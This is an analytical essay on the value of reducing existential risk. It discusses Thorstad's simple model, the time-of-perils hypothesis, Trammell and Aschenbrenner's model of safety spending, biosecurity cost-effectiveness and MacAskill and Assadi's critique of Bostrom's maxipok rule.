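Growth makes risk reduction more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds far more value when risk is low than when it is high. A civilisation that spread through space at a steady speed in all directions might grow cubically for a while. Thorstad doubts that this would happen, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

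Exponential growth could make the expected value infinite. At a risk of 20% per century, that happens if each century is worth at least 25% more than the one before. He considers endless exponential growth implausible, pointing out that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

However, growth doesn't have to continue forever to change the result. Suppose the risk stays at 20%, but after ten centuries humanity has spread so widely that each later century is worth a million present ones. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 10,700 present centuries, even though humanity has only an 11% chance of getting that far. If the expansion takes a hundred centuries, the same cut is again worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity has almost no chance of reaching it. Thorstad also makes this point about timing.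 People who rely on a vast future in space need humanity to get there soon or to become much safer on the way.

### What lasting safety changes

The Simple Model looks very different if the danger is temporary. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. The safe period is worth v(1 − s)/s to anyone who reaches it, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

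fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is always less than one century. In the second term, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period, and the last factor is the value of the safety that follows.

For example, suppose existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls, and an intervention cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The chance of surviving this century rises by 2 percentage points, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, the safe period is worth 9,999 centuries, so the cut is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999, or about 160 centuries. If the later risk is 1% per century, the safe period is worth only 99 centuries and the cut about 1.6.

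| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to the situation of someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life would follow, that person should spend a great deal on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time they have.

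A short time of perils also reverses his result about pessimism. If risk is high for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries when that risk starts at 20%, but only about 20 when it starts at 2%. A higher present risk makes a proportional cut more valuable until the risk reaches roughly one divided by the number of dangerous centuries. So pessimism about present risk supports the case for reducing it only if later risk is expected to be low.

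### A hundred million lives, and the price of biosecurity

In 2013 Bostrom used the low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth to argue that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objects that this treats a change in cumulative risk as a change in this century's risk. For all those people to live, humanity must survive for ten million centuries. If the risk were the same every century, it would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century to give humanity even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long. That is roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6.

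This is a good objection if the risk is constant, but a weaker one if the risk will fall. If humanity would have a 10% chance of lasting the full ten million centuries once it had survived this one, lowering this century's risk by a ten-millionth would be enough to give Bostrom's result.

Thorstad also criticises calculations that include only one danger. People who survive a pandemic may still die in a war. His main example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and they used three methods to estimate the risk. Thorstad recalculated the cost per year of life saved after allowing for all other existential risks, and then also assumed that the cut lasts for only one century.

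| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, lasting cut | Total risk 20%, one-century cut | Total risk 1%, one-century cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

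Much of this spending would still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life. But the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, and most of the corrected figures are well above that. The estimates of biological risk vary by a factor of more than 10,000, so they matter at least as much as the corrections.

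### Will the time of perils end?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, thinks existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists his seven reasons. Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation will stop biological threats. Neutral countries will withstand a nuclear winter. Local production will make economies easier to rebuild, and space settlements will survive disasters on Earth. AI that shares human goals will block AI that doesn't. Finally, advanced technology will make policies stable, so AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

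The first four are mostly engineering problems, and some of the work has begun. The last two could reduce the risk much further, but they require a trustworthy AI guardian, which nobody yet knows how to build.

Thorstad examines three arguments for expecting a safer future and finds none of them strong enough. One, from the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord, is that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire patience, prudence and other virtues with age. Thorstad asks why humanity should become wiser, and how much safer that would make people. If humanity became more united, for example, a government that represents 5% of people might come to represent everyone and care twenty times as much about a global danger, but a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. He also expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

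The argument about unity leaves out that countries that truly united would no longer have reasons to attack one another. Unity could therefore remove some dangers directly, as well as making governments care more. But Thorstad is right that neither Sagan nor Ord gives a mechanism for a large and rapid fall in risk.

Another argument is that people will settle space. He replies, as others have, that this mainly removes natural risks, which are a tiny part of total risk. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but nobody will build those for millennia. The remaining argument is that people will buy more safety as they get richer, and he considers it one of the best.

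He deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the time of perils. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it leaves two of Shulman's strongest reasons unanswered.

The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, Matthew Rendall calculates that at this rate humanity would have a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years. Rendall argues that some risks are more like a single trial than a recurring one. For example, if the first superintelligent AI were safe and prevented anyone from building a dangerous one, people wouldn't face the same risk again every century.

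Humans could hardly have survived for 3,000 centuries at anything like today's estimated risk, so anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already believes that the risk has risen sharply. A later fall would be no more surprising than that rise, but the risk could also stay high for as long as people keep inventing dangerous things.

Someone who is unsure can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% until humanity dies out. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries on average, nearly all of it from the hopeful case. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues similarly that even a low probability of reaching lasting safety gives risk reduction enormous expected value.

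In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this "the nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for it, so its supporters can't simply assume a probability of 10%.

Both sides have a point. A 10% chance of reaching a low-risk state doesn't seem too high, given the past and the number of ways risk might fall. But the calculation becomes less trustworthy as the assumed later risk gets smaller. If that risk were one in a billion per century, even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that state would make the same cut worth about 16 centuries. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance here.

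### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the time of perils to end. In their model, A is the most that people could consume with the technology they have, and x is the share that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ × Aᵅ × xᵝ,

where δ is a constant and β is greater than α. In their main simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level and use all the new wealth for safety, x halves and the risk falls by half.

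Poor societies have little reason to give up consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters greatly to them and they have a less comfortable future to protect. As people get richer, another dollar adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. In the model, societies accept rising risk at first and later spend more and more on safety, so risk climbs and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

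Whether humanity has any chance of lasting forever depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. To someone twice as rich, a dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and about 35% as much when γ is 1.5. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially, which is fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and that is too slow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a common estimate.

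Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, reaches nearly 0.2% around the middle of the century and then declines. The simulated chance of surviving every human-made danger from now on is about 65%. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so this isn't a forecast.

With the same numbers, risk falls by only about 0.4% a year in the long run, so halving it takes around 170 years. People also have to give up a growing share of what they could consume, eventually nearly all of it. Their consumption still grows by about 0.8% a year, compared with the 2% the economy could have supported. Voters might accept this if their lives kept improving, but no society has yet made a sacrifice close to this size.

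The model applies best to dangers that come from having a technology, such as a world full of nuclear missiles. For these dangers, stagnation is fatal in the long run because it leaves the risk constant. Returning to the technology of 1924 would lower the risk at first, but people would have to live through the same arms races again. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would let humanity skip ten dangerous years and raise its chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

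Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. The 2024 version largely answers this by making risk depend directly on technology. He also objected that safety research can itself be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection, and that real governments don't spend the ideal amount on safety. The objection about government spending still stands, since each country would like others to pay and future people have no vote.

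### When faster progress raises the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration reduces the chance of surviving for ever to zero. Suppose safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology develops, and the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving for ever is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, that chance is zero, because safety measures improve too slowly to offset the added risk.

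Selective acceleration can also be dangerous. The favourable result assumes that every technology arrives sooner by the same amount, so it does not apply if work on engineered viruses speeds up without faster work on vaccines.

The danger may also come from making a discovery rather than from living with it afterward, as in Bostrom's urn of inventions. Suppose each of ten future discoveries has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 18% whether people make them in ten years or a thousand. If they never make the discoveries, the risk is zero, so stagnation is the safest choice. If hurrying doubles the risk of each discovery, the total rises to about 34%. Good policy can sometimes make acceleration safer even then, because people who face several dangers at once have more reason to pay for protection that works against all of them.

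Which description fits is a factual question for each technology. The second seems closer for superintelligent AI, because most of the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe comes from building it for the first time. The case for faster progress is therefore weakest for AI, the largest risk in Ord's estimate.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that people who quickly lose interest in extra consumption should be wary of AI. In one version of its model, transformative AI speeds up growth, but the risk of extinction rises with consumption. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner's γ is above 1, an ideal planner will accept very little existential risk, however fast the growth. So the same attitude to wealth that gives humanity a chance of lasting safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is a reason to refuse dangerous AI-driven growth in this one.

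*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* concludes that faster progress in science as a whole is probably good and may end a time of perils sooner, but that there is a real chance it does harm. With the superforecasters' estimates of biological risk, the benefits of science are essentially the same whether the perilous period begins next year or in fifteen years.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to adopt strict rules sooner. They don't present this result as an argument against regulation.

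### Bostrom's maxipok rule

Even if reducing existential risk is extremely valuable, it might not be the only thing that matters in the long run. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their longer paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), argue that following this rule could make the future worse.

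In their example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making every later century 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future is 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

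The government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5%. Removing all of the 1 in 6 risk that Ord estimates would raise the expected value from about 83% to 95%.

According to MacAskill and Assadi, maxipok makes sense if possible futures are either nearly worthless or extremely good, with hardly anything in between. They consider three reasons to believe this. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually come close to the best possible one. They reply that an immortal dictator might never discover what is good, or might discover it and not care.

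Second, value may have an upper limit. If so, a hundred billion free and happy people might already be close to the best possible outcome, and survival would be nearly all that mattered. But it is much harder to believe that there is a limit to how bad suffering can make an outcome. If there isn't, even a tiny chance of a vast and terrible future could outweigh all the good ones, and the theory might recommend extinction.

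The third is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other, in which case a civilisation that did something else with its resources would be nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no firm view on whether this is true, but points out that different groups could divide space among themselves. If a group that controlled 40% of the resources used them in the best way, the future would have about 40% of its possible value.

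Some people defend maxipok by arguing that only extinction has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, because AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and settlers might be able to defend whole star systems. They would broaden the priority from existential risk to "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include settling the rights of digital minds and the rules for dividing up space.

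Readers who commented on *Against Maxipok* made some good replies. One pointed out that a rule of thumb can't be false, and should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other rules. The same reader thought a weaker assumption might be enough. If most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures would destroy more than 90% of those futures' value, they already count as existential catastrophes. Another said that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it.

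Thorstad's models don't settle this dispute, because a short future makes both reducing risk and improving future centuries less valuable. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%, which raises the expected value of the future by 2.5%. Making every future century 5% better adds twice as much, whether the future's expected value equals that of four centuries or four million.

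Maxipok remains a sensible rule for choosing between measures that affect only the chance of survival, such as two designs for a refuge. It is least reliable for judging world governments, AI guardians and compulsory ideologies, because these could both save humanity and permanently change how people live.

### Is effort pointless without a guarantee?

Reducing existential risk can be worthwhile even if no strategy can guarantee survival. A fatalist might argue that nothing anyone does makes a difference because humanity will die out eventually, but reducing the risk can change how long it survives. In the Simple Model, permanently halving the risk from 20% to 10% per century raises the expected future from four centuries to nine. The chance of surviving forever is zero in both cases, but five extra centuries of human life are worth having.

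Another argument for fatalism is that people are clueless about the distant effects of what they do, so any attempt to help may be as likely to do harm as good. This is a good reason to be wary of a permanent world government, but a much weaker reason to avoid locking up virus samples or keeping a food reserve, whose main effects people can foresee.

People should still reduce the risks they can reduce cheaply now, even when the danger is very high and will last a long time, which makes fatalism more tempting. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century even if the risk starts at 90%. A long period of danger can justify giving more money to the poor and less to ambitious plans for the year 5000, just as the person in Thorstad's example who faces a year of deadly days might reasonably spend more on enjoying them.

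Pessimism may also be self-fulfilling. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces people's incentive to prevent it. The chance of one's own death has less of this effect on people who care about their descendants, who would still benefit from what they save. Extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Similarly, in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who expect a better future spend more on safety now. A society convinced it was doomed would spend less, and its risk would rise.

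People therefore need reasons to reduce existential risk that still apply if the future is short. The most obvious is that extinction would kill everyone alive. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction in the next few years by 1 in 10,000. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, the programme saves an expected 32 million years of life. At $50,000 per year of life, which is within the range many governments accept, it would be worth up to $1.6 trillion. The best health charities save a year of life for $100, so the programme would be a better choice than funding them if it cost less than $3.2 billion. Neither figure counts anyone who hasn't been born yet.

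*The Paradox of Doom* begins with the thought that although each of us will die, "we had better not all die on the same day." People who die in ordinary times leave children, students and unfinished work to others. People who care about a language, a science or a religious tradition usually want it to outlast them, and even one more century of human survival would allow that.

Many measures that reduce existential risk also prevent smaller disasters. The superforecasters' median estimates were 9% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and 1% for extinction. Taken at face value, these imply an 8% chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Such catastrophes would then kill, on average, at least 0.8% of the world's population, compared with 1% for extinction. Better disease monitoring, or fewer missiles on alert, could save a great many people even if humanity was never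 going to die out.
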